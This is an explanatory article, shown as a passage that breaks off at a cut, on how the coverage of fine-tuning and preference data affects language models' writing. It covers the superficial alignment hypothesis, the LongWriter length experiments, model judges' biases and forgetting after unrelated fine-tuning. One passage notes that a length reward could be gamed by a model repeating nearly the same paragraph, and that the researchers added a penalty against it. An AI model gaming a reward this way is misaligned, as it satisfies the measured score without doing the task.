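# How the coverage of alignment fine-tuning data limits or preserves a language model's writing abilities

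## How a pretrained model becomes an assistant, and what coverage means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, including novels, forum posts, manuals, verse and computer code. They then train it on a far smaller set of examples so that it answers requests as an assistant would. This smaller set has many examples of some kinds of writing and hardly any of others. *Weaver: Foundation Models for Creative Writing*, a 2024 paper that introduced a family of models for professional writing, claimed that such general-purpose data limits how well a model writes.

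If the claim is right, the second round of training could be doing damage either by destroying an ability the model had or by changing how often the model uses an ability it still has. Someone who asks for a ghost story and gets a tidy moral tale can't tell from the story which has happened, but a better prompt or a little more training will help only if the model still has the ability.

### From predicting text to answering requests

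A pretrained model, or base model, has learned a single task. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to real text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A model that has to predict all of this learns to produce pastiche, bad poetry and legal prose, but it does not learn to treat an instruction as something to carry out. Given the words "Write a story about a flood", a base model may produce a story or the next exercise on the worksheet, because both are plausible continuations.

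Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. In Olmo 3, as in many other recent models, it has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of an instruction and a response. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as the negative log-probability of the response tokens given the instruction:

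loss = −Σⱼ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁)

Here I is the instruction and C₁, C₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. The loss is zero for a response to which the model already assigns a probability of 1 and high for an unlikely one, so training moves probability towards the responses in the dataset. This can teach a model to answer a request for a story with a story, and also how long the story should be and how to write it. The loss doesn't measure quality, so a dull response counts as much as a fine one. A genre that is missing from the data has no direct influence on the loss. The model can also imitate its training examples rather closely. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with a variant that also counts the instruction tokens in the loss, and the ordinary version produced text that overlapped more with the training examples.

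Preference training starts from pairs of responses to one prompt, with a mark for the better one. In the older form of the method, developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the model that came out of SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved away from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where a model without it might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y,

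P_new(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β)

The best model by this standard is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted according to reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. A response with a higher reward becomes more likely relative to one with a lower reward, and this effect is stronger when β is small. A response that the reference model could never produce still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

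Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the reward becomes β times the logarithm of P_new / P_ref, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and therefore cancels when two responses meet. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β log(P_new(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − β log(P_new(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)))

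where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO can thus teach avoidance, which SFT cannot do directly: a cliché that turns up in the rejected stories and never in the chosen ones becomes rarer. But the loss cannot separate what a rater liked from what merely came with it. If the chosen stories also happen to be longer, the model learns to write at length. Ettinger and colleagues observed that preference data often promotes wordy answers, and they adjusted the data for their chat model to counter this.

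The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to compute the reward. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 program compares the model's answer with a known solution and returns 1 or 0. For instructions with formal constraints, it returns 1 only if the response meets all of them. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so training favours responses that scored above the average. A program can check that a story has 500 words and mentions a bicycle, but not whether its ending is good. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues therefore had another language model grade the responses between 0 and 1, so training favours whatever that model rates highly. They also dropped the KL penalty from this stage, reporting that training stayed stable without it, which leaves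 no term in their objective to draw the model back towards the variety it started with.

### Four dimensions of coverage

Coverage is the range of what the post-training data contains. A dataset can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, and four respects matter for writing.

Coverage is most visible in tasks and genres. The SFT data for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers, holds about 2.27 million examples. Some 72% of them come from collections of mathematics, science and code problems, and creative writing has no category of its own. Stories can still enter through some 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. But chat data has its own skew. While preparing chat prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage, Ettinger and colleagues found a lot of role-play. One character, Natsuki, appeared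 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 samples, so they capped every character at ten appearances.

Length is a separate dimension of coverage, since a dataset may contain plenty of fiction but no long stories. If every story ends within 2,000 words, the data has no example of an assistant sustaining a plot for 10,000 words.

The source of a response is the person or model that wrote it. Two datasets can have the same prompts but entirely different prose if novelists wrote the responses in one and a chatbot wrote those in the other. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant for everyday chat, Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If those responses include fiction, the model learns to write fiction in GPT-4.1's style.

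The fourth dimension of coverage is which responses are preferred. In much of the Olmo 3 preference data, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. This contrast works well for reasoning, where the larger model is clearly right more often. For stories, it reinforces the larger model's habits along with its competence. Preference data can also teach a model to avoid a kind of writing that the data contains. If raters keep choosing happy endings, the sad endings appear only as rejected responses.

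### Default and reachable writing

A small invented example shows what an uneven dataset does. Suppose a base model answers "write a story" in a plain style 60% of the time and in a literary style 40% of the time. Its developers then run SFT on stories of which 95% are plain. If p is the probability that the model gives to the plain style, the part of the average loss that depends on the choice of style is

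−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = 0.95. With enough training, the model ends up with the share in the data, whatever its habits were before. (Real styles have no such clean border, and real training stops short of the minimum.)

If a user asks for 16 stories, the chance that the base model writes at least one literary story is 1 − 0.6¹⁶, or over 99.9%. After SFT, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

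Preference training can take this further. Suppose raters slightly prefer plain stories, so that the plain style gets one extra point of reward, and β is 0.5. By the formula above, the odds in favour of plain stories grow by a factor of e² (about 7.4), from 19:1 to about 140:1.

| Stage | Share of literary stories | Chance of at least one in 16 | Stories needed for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
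| Base model | 40% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| After SFT | 5% | 56% | 14 |
| After preference training (β = 0.5) | 0.7% | 11% | 98 |

If β were 0.1, the literary share would drop to about one story in 420,000, even though the raters' preference would be no stronger. If the raters had liked both styles equally, the share would have stayed at 5%.

Fine-tuning in this example changed the model's default writing, meaning what it produces when someone asks plainly, but did not remove the literary style from the model. Its reachable writing, meaning what it can still produce with the right prompt or a little further training, may have changed much less. A user could draw more samples and pick a literary one, and the last column of the table shows how much sampling this takes. They could also ask for "a literary story", though the plain stories in the data do not determine how the model responds to that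 different prompt. A developer could also fine-tune the model briefly on literary stories. There is reason to think the model has lost the ability only if all such attempts fail, and even then a cleverer attempt might have succeeded.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) supports this idea theoretically, but it uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses. It finds that coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for the success of post-training and of best-of-N, which means drawing many samples and keeping the best. The paper's definition applies to the pretrained model's 5% share of literary stories, while the four dimensions describe the coverage of the training set, including its 95% share of plain stories.

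### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that post-training mostly changes a model's default behavior. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Human annotators compared its answers with GPT-4's on 300 prompts and judged them as good or better in 43% of cases.

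Zhou and colleagues took 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 50 from a collection of language tasks and 150 from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The WritingPrompts stories and poems made up 15% of the examples but only about 6% of the response text, because they averaged 274 tokens, compared with 1,811 for a wikiHow article. The team deliberately combined varied tasks with a uniform style of answer. They filtered out first-person answers from Stack Exchange, and they selected the Reddit examples by hand because popular replies there tend towards jokes and sarcasm.

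To test whether variety in the prompts matters, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, and then trained the same model separately on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. GPT-3.5 graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the Stack Exchange version scored significantly higher. Using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data brought no further gain. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in more than the variety of their prompts. The grading scale is also poorly suited to judging fiction, because a 6 requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, which short stories rarely use. The experiment is therefore evidence about helpful answers, but provides little evidence about fiction.

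Two smaller tests address gaps in coverage more directly. Early versions of LIMA could not reliably follow a request for a particular structure, such as an article with several named parts. Adding six examples largely fixed this, and the model then produced a marketing plan with the requested sections, although no example contained a marketing plan. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. These abilities must have been largely present already, because six examples are too few to teach a model to organise a document. Without those six examples, though, the model would have seemed unable to do it.

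The main objection to the hypothesis is that it holds for style but not for skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of data for single tasks. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning in mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. They also trained one copy of a Llama 3 model on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics version solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA version solved 14.7%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons. This also weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which relied on similar preference judgments, though mostly by people.

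Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the disagreement over the hypothesis to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They restate it as the claim that, given a pretrained model, the shortest program that brings the model to a given score is short for many hard tasks. The program's length includes any prompt, data or weights it contains. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to reach 72.2% on school mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more data was needed is compatible with this, because a higher target score may take a longer program. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or more, and post-training makes it reachable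 with a short program. One weakness is that the models' post-training already included training data for two of the main tests. The shortest program also cannot be computed, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, and failing to find a short program does not show that none exists.

Both sides tested tasks such as mathematics, code and translation, where people agree on how to score answers. Extending the argument to writing requires a way to score stories.

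### Measuring quality and variety

The most direct way to judge writing is to show readers two texts written to the same prompt and ask which is better. The readers may be experts, such as published authors and editors, or lay people, often crowd workers. For LIMA's answers, which were mostly practical, two crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Fiction leaves more room for taste. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reviews results for the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which splits creativity into separate tests, and reports that raters agree only moderately on any single test but strongly on the total.

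Many researchers use a language model to judge writing because human reading is slow. Known faults of such judges include position bias (favouring a response for its place in the order), verbosity bias (favouring longer responses) and self-enhancement (favouring their own output) (*SAGE*, 2026). *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares a model judge with blind human ratings of 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The model judge gave them 4.90 and 5.00. Because it gave every machine story full marks for creativity, its scores could not distinguish the five models. Its rankings of the human stories agreed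 weakly with people's on creativity and not at all on surprise.

Those human stories came from an internet forum, so the near-tie does not show that models write as well as professionals, and the study used only one judge. But model judges have favoured machine text in other studies too. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of scientific literature reviews first, while the model judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on a scale like that of chess ratings. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to score machine texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed closer to human raters. Labels also affected the two judges in *The Silent Judge* (2025), which favoured responses marked as an expert's over those marked as a person's, and favoured both over those marked as a language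 model's, without mentioning the label's influence.

Other evidence is more favorable to model judges. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of human preferences in creative writing, found that the strongest general-purpose judges come close to models trained specially for the task. *SAGE* reports agreement above 94% between repeated evaluations of literary texts, but all the evaluations came from one model, GPT-5-mini, which could be consistently wrong. Model judges seem safest for comparing texts of similar origin. Readers need to check their verdicts when human prose is compared with machine prose, or when a judge is related to a model that wrote one of the texts.

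Variety calls for a different instrument. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when the directions coincide. For n responses to one prompt, output diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

diversity = average of (1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)) over all pairs i < j

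In the invented example, suppose every plain story is at distance d from every literary one, and stories in the same style are at distance zero. Two random stories from the base model differ in style with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the expected diversity is 0.48d. After SFT, the expected diversity is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × d = 0.095d, a fall of 80%. If readers enjoy both styles equally, the average quality does not change.

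This is why the two results need separate reporting. A quality score is based on one text at a time, so it cannot show that the next fifteen are the same. Distance can rise for bad reasons as well as good ones, and sixteen pages of unrelated nonsense could score very well. Tutone and colleagues applied the distance measure to sentences within single stories and found that stories with more varied sentences tended, if anything, to get slightly lower creativity ratings from human readers. They suspect that a story becomes less coherent when it keeps introducing new things without connecting them.

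## Output length: the LongWriter experiment

Length is easier to study than quality or variety, because a program can count words. In 2024, chat models could read 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but stopped writing after about 2,000 words, no matter how many the user asked for. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to a shortage of long answers in SFT data.

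LongWriter first measured how long a text models would write. The test used eight instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, such as a request for an article on the history of the Roman Empire, each at six requested lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. All eight models tested reached a maximum of around 2,000 words. No answer reached its model's technical cap on output, so these caps did not cause the limit. Requests for more than 10,000 words produced shorter answers on average because the models refused more often. The limit also affected real users, since over 1% of prompts in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words.

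### Cutting long answers out of the training data

Base models see documents far longer than 2,000 words in pretraining, so Bai and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was limiting output length. They took GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter base model, and 180,000 chat examples from the GLM-4 family's SFT data. They made three smaller training sets by removing examples with answers over a different maximum length for each set. They trained a copy of the model on each set and asked the copies for texts of up to 4,000 words.

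| Longest answer kept | Share of the 180,000 examples | Longest output of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The models' maximum output length rose with the maximum answer length in their training data. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words added back only about 3,400 examples to a set of 176,400, yet the longest output doubled. The percentages imply that the full dataset contained only about 180 answers of more than 2,000 words.

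The experiment confounds length with type of task, because answers of more than 500 words are more likely to be essays, reports or stories than definitions or recipes. The copy with the 500-word cutoff was trained on shorter essays, but probably also on fewer of them, and on fewer examples overall. A cleaner design would keep every task and shorten its answer. Bai and colleagues next did the reverse and added long answers, which is a useful check.

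### Writing long examples in pieces

A model that stops at 2,000 words can't write a 10,000-word training example in one go. Bai and colleagues therefore built AgentWrite, a procedure in which GPT-4o writes a long text in sections.

AgentWrite first gives GPT-4o the user's instruction and asks for a plan. Each line of the plan states the main point of one section and its length, which must be between 200 and 1,000 words. AgentWrite then requests the sections one at a time, each time giving GPT-4o the original instruction, the whole plan and everything it has written so far. A program then joins the sections. This raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The team also tried requesting all the sections at once, which is faster, but the text was less coherent because GPT-4o wrote each section without seeing the others. Even when it wrote the sections in sequence,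 GPT-4o sometimes repeated earlier material or stopped to summarise it.

To build the LongWriter-6k training set, the team collected 6,000 real instructions that called for more than 2,000 words, half from GLM-4's own data and half from WildChat. They ran AgentWrite on each instruction, removed failed outputs, and deleted leftover labels such as "paragraph 1". Most of the resulting texts had between 2,000 and 10,000 words. The team then trained GLM-4-9B on a mix of these texts and the 180,000 chat examples. The new model, LongWriter-9B, learned to write a long text in a single response.

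Averaging the training loss within each answer and then across answers gives tokens in long answers less weight. In a batch with one answer of 200 tokens and one of 10,000, each token in the short answer has a weight of 1/400 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/20,000, which is 50 times less. Bai and colleagues found that this weakened performance on long tasks. They averaged over all the tokens in the batch instead, which gives every token in this example a weight of 1/10,200. LongWriter-6k made up only about 3% of the examples, but with this loss its influence depended on its much larger share of the text.

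### What the long examples changed

The team tested the models on 120 writing instructions that each stated a length. If the user asks for *l* words and the model delivers *l′*, the length score is

100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if the text is too long,

100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) if it is too short.

A text of exactly the requested length scores 100. For a request of 10,000 words, a text of 5,000 words gives l/l′ = 2 and a score of 50. A text of 2,000 words gives l/l′ = 5 and a score of 0, as does any text up to a third of the requested length. Excess length lowers the score less than a shortfall does, so a text of 20,000 words would score 67.

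To isolate the effect of the long examples, Bai and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B on three mixtures. The first had only the 180,000 chat examples. The second added LongWriter-6k to them, and the third instead added 6,000 long texts from the model's pretraining data, each with an instruction that a model had written to fit it.

| Words requested | Chat data only | With LongWriter-6k | With pretraining texts |
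|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 18.1 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 0 | 80.3 | 0 |

In the longest range, LongWriter-6k raised the score from 0 to 80.3. The 0 is an average over 27 prompts, so without the long examples no answer exceeded a third of the requested length. The scores for shorter requests barely moved, so the model had not simply learned to write more regardless of the request. The new limit on output length again followed the data. LongWriter-6k contained fewer than 100 texts of 20,000 words or more, and the trained models stopped between 10,000 and 20,000 words.

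Quality scores also rose, from 71.9 to 77.3 in the longest range, but this evidence is weaker because GPT-4o both judged the outputs and had written the long examples. To check that the outputs were connected texts, not strings of unrelated passages, the team measured how well two other models predicted them. Predictions improved towards the end, as they should when later passages build on earlier ones. Repetition would have the same effect, so the test can't rule out padding.

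Bai and colleagues also tried preference training. They sampled four texts for each of about 4,000 long-form instructions, scored them for quality and length, and used the best as the chosen response and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected response. DPO on these pairs and about 50,000 general ones raised the length score in the longest range from 80.3 to 90.3, and human annotators preferred the DPO model's texts to LongWriter-9B's in 58% of cases. Training the model to write a plan before the text made little difference.

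LongWriter suggests that GLM-4-9B lacked the habit of writing at length. The 6,000 training texts were probably too few to teach the ability itself, as were the six examples that fixed LIMA's trouble with structure. GPT-4o could produce texts of 20,000 words without any additional training when it was prompted differently.

### Why the pretraining texts failed

The third mixture in the table used instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes an instruction for an existing text and the text serves as the response. The texts had between 2,000 and 32,000 words, as long as those in LongWriter-6k, but the length scores were no better than with chat data alone. Long answers in the training data are therefore not enough by themselves to improve these scores.

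Bai and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the texts came from web pages and had messy formatting and other noise, even though a model had selected the better ones. The invented instructions also differed from what real users type, so the trained model may not have connected real requests with long answers.

Later work suggests that this particular dataset was at fault. In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) paired 6,000 human-written texts with backtranslated instructions and added a length request to each. Fine-tuning on this data raised the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, from 3.4 to 58.3 on their own benchmark, compared with 58.5 for data from the LongWriter method. The same data worked badly on a Llama model of similar size, which scored 18.5 for length and began to repeat itself. The developers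 of Weaver, the family of professional writing models, also used backtranslation successfully.

Missing length requests probably don't fully explain the original failure. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that 70.9% of the prompts in LongWriter-6k stated no length either. In another LongWriter-6k example, a user asks for a 50,000-word romance and gets about 16,000 words. The dataset worked despite these faults, perhaps because its instructions came from real users and clearly called for long texts.

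### Lengthening a model without borrowed examples

AgentWrite relied on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one in training. Quan and colleagues removed this dependence with a method called Self-Lengthen, in which a chat model produces its own long examples. It uses two copies of the model. The Generator answers an instruction, and the Extender makes the answer longer in two steps:

1. The Extender expands the first half of the answer to roughly the length of the whole.
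2. It then receives the complete answer together with the first two thirds of that expansion, and continues from there to the end. Dropping the last third keeps the expansion from closing too early.

The program applies this up to three times to each answer. It discards results that are repetitive, unfinished or barely longer than before, and keeps more of the longest ones. Fine-tuning then teaches the Generator to write the long version directly and the Extender to produce it from the short one. After three such rounds, the average output grew from about 1,000 words to about 8,000. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length score rose to 60.5, slightly above its score with GPT-4o's examples, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.9 to 72.5. Alibaba used the method in its Qwen2.5 models.

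Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used no long demonstrations and instead trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning. As in the last stage of Olmo 3, training favoured responses that scored above their group's average. The score combined three rewards. The reward for writing quality came from a model trained on human preferences. The format reward penalised repetition, since a model could otherwise reach any length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. The length reward compared the response's length with a suitable range, which another model had estimated from the prompt.

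With the length reward, a model can learn to write texts longer than any it has been shown. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, and a shorter text gets a reward equal to its length divided by 2,700. A draft of 1,350 words gets 0.5, and one of 1,620 words gets 0.6. Training makes the longer draft more probable, so the next group of drafts is a little longer on average, and the process repeats. This only requires that the model's initial drafts vary in length.

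Wu and colleagues compared this with SFT on LongWriter-6k and ordinary chat data, starting from the same base model. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the reinforcement learning version scored 1,221 and the SFT version 964. Pretraining the base model on another 30 billion tokens first, mostly books, reports and papers, raised the reinforcement learning version's rating by 226 points, to 1,447, but the SFT version's by only 7, to 971. Asking the model to think before writing also mattered, since the rating was only 668 without it. Qwen2.5-72B judged the outputs, and the team had built its quality reward from the same model, so the ratings probably favoured the version trained on that reward.

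LongWriter-Zero did much worse in an outside test on fiction. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, asked 15 models, and several variants of their own, for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. When asked for fewer than 4,000 words, LongWriter-Zero wrote 2.5 to 3.5 times the requested length, and it repeated itself heavily. Training with this reward had taught the model to write long texts, but not to stop at the right place.

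### Output length in 2026

The strongest models no longer have the 2,000-word limit. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave many models the same 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 1,241 words on average, while GPT-5 wrote 9,050 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 8,929. Several other models current at the time still fell far short of the requested length, including Grok 4 (2,765 words) and Kimi K2 (3,227).

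Rajendhran and colleagues found that the gap between requested and delivered length grows as requests get longer. The figures are the average length delivered as a percentage of the length requested.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 words requested | 4,000–6,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152% | 126% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106% | 120% | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 126% | 93% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 102% | 101% | 82% |
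| Gemma 4 31B | 101% | 64% | 36% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 93% | 38% | 23% |
| LongWriter-8B (2024) | 134% | 116% | 71% |
| LongWriter-Zero (2025) | 255% | 188% | 103% |

The researchers limited the GPT, Claude and Gemini models to 16,384 output tokens, which may have shortened some of their longest stories. But this limit can't explain Gemini's low figures. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) allowed at least 65,536 tokens and requested about 6,200 words on average, yet Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 all wrote around 3,000 words. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote close to 6,700.

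Average lengths near the target can hide large misses. Only 9.6% of GPT-5.4's stories came within 10% of the requested length, compared with 38.4% of Claude's. Length can also vary between runs of the same prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each instruction five times on mostly older models. In the worst case for LongWriter-8B, the standard deviation of the length exceeded the mean.

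Some newer models write too much instead of too little. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning test with a 3,000-word limit, Claude Opus 5 went over the limit in 27 of 30 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash went over in all 30, averaging 5,239 words. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit every time.

For much longer texts, researchers still divide the work as AgentWrite did. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes requesting 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-5's essays averaged 313,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and GPT-4o mini's averaged 28,000 characters. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used chapter-by-chapter prompts because long generation remains hard for many models, particularly open ones.

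### Do models still need long demonstrations?

A few hundred examples may be enough for a model that is already an assistant. Chen and colleagues kept only the 666 examples in LongWriter-6k whose prompts stated a length and whose answers came fairly close to it. They fine-tuned the chat version of GLM-4-9B on these and about 13,000 general examples. The model's length score rose from 52.8 to 77.4, close to LongWriter-9B's 78.6, with less than 4% as much training. Its quality score hardly changed.

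A model can sometimes write more than its longest fine-tuning example. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, another chat model, on 1,388 published stories, none longer than 4,000 words. They trained one copy with SFT. It wrote about four times too much when asked for 1,000 to 2,000 words, and the quality of its stories collapsed. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, using a model as judge and adding the human story for each prompt as an extra example to learn from. When asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, this copy wrote 72% of the requested length, or well over 4,000 words on average. The original model had written 88%, so it could already write at length before the training. The reinforcement learning improved the quality of these long stories, raising their score from −11.8 to 44.1 on a scale where human stories of that length scored 71.4.

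Lengthening texts may not even require training. He et al. raised one model's average output by 148% just by changing the probabilities of certain tokens while it wrote, and reported that quality held up. But when Quan et al. tried to force longer texts with standard settings such as a minimum length, human raters saw quality fall sharply after 2,000 words.

Training on long demonstrations is thus one way to enable a model to write long texts, but no longer the only way. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their post-training data, so it is unknown which method enabled GPT-5 and Claude to write 9,000-word stories.

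It is also harder to keep 9,000 words consistent than to write them. Li and colleagues used a model to find contradictions, such as a change in a character's name or age, and found that the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. GPT-5 made about one per 90,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one per 19,000. Wan and Chen (2026) address this problem in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* with a system that tracks the story's state as it writes. They report stories of up to 100,000 words with no noticeable loss of consistency or quality as length increases.

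## Fine-tuning on data that contains little or no writing

The chat data in the LongWriter experiments included stories and essays, though few long ones. Developers also fine-tune models on data with no stories or essays, such as survey answers or mathematics problems. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a chat model on answers from a television game show and then asked it for stories and jokes. Many of the pieces it wrote were unfinished.

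### Stories and jokes after game-show training

Jo wanted a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as people's, which would help researchers to simulate surveys. The training data came from *Family Feud*, a show that puts each question to 100 people. Asked for something people read besides books, 49 of them answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, to minimise

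loss = −Σ P(answer) log Q(answer)

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the model's probability for it. The loss is smallest when the two match. In practice Jo computed it token by token, with extra weight on the first token. Training used about 870 questions. On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.67, so the model learned the task only in part.

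Jo then asked the model eight unrelated questions before and after this training, sampling 100 responses to each question from each version. Only two asked for creative writing ("Tell me a short story" and "Tell me a joke"), so the evidence on writing is 200 responses per version.

The original model finished its stories and jokes. The fine-tuned model left about one story in three unfinished and wrote more often about a girl in a village. Its jokes consistently stopped at the set-up, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" They were also more varied than the original model's jokes, which were mostly of one type. The training may have increased this variety by rewarding the model for spreading probability over several first words, but that doesn't explain why the stories became more alike.

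Jo read the responses for general trends and did not score them, so there is no count of the unfinished jokes and no measure of their variety. With 100 stories, the estimate of one in three has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The results might differ for a larger model.

The model fine-tuned on game-show data became more accurate on MMLU, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the damage to its writing. Jo trained another copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about political opinions, where the answer is a single letter. That copy became less accurate on MMLU, but its free-form responses showed no visible change. Neither dataset contained any writing, but the game-show data probably taught the model when to stop. Its answers were a word or two long, each followed by a marker that ends the response, and after training on them the model also wrote less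 on average in reply to unrelated questions.

### How unrelated data can change writing

A language model uses the same weights for game shows and ghost stories. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient of the loss on the new data, *g*(new). If *g*(story) is the gradient of the loss on stories, the effect of one step on that loss is approximately

change in story loss ≈ −η × *g*(story) · *g*(new)

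Fine-tuning on the new data makes the model better at stories if the gradient of the loss on that data points in a similar direction to the gradient of the loss on stories. The model gets worse at stories if the two gradients point in opposite directions, and changes little if they are perpendicular. Training computes only the gradient for the new data, so nothing stops the story loss from rising.

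A small change in a model's behavior can do a lot of harm in a long text. If fine-tuning adds a 2% chance that the model ends its response after any given sentence, one-sentence answers hardly suffer, but a 20-sentence story has only a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of reaching its ending, so about a third of such stories break off. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model could leave many stories unfinished while keeping most of its ability to tell them.

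### Forgetting or a shifted default

When a model loses old abilities during new training, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The term covers both the destruction of an ability and a change in what the model does by default. Zheng, Cai and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025).

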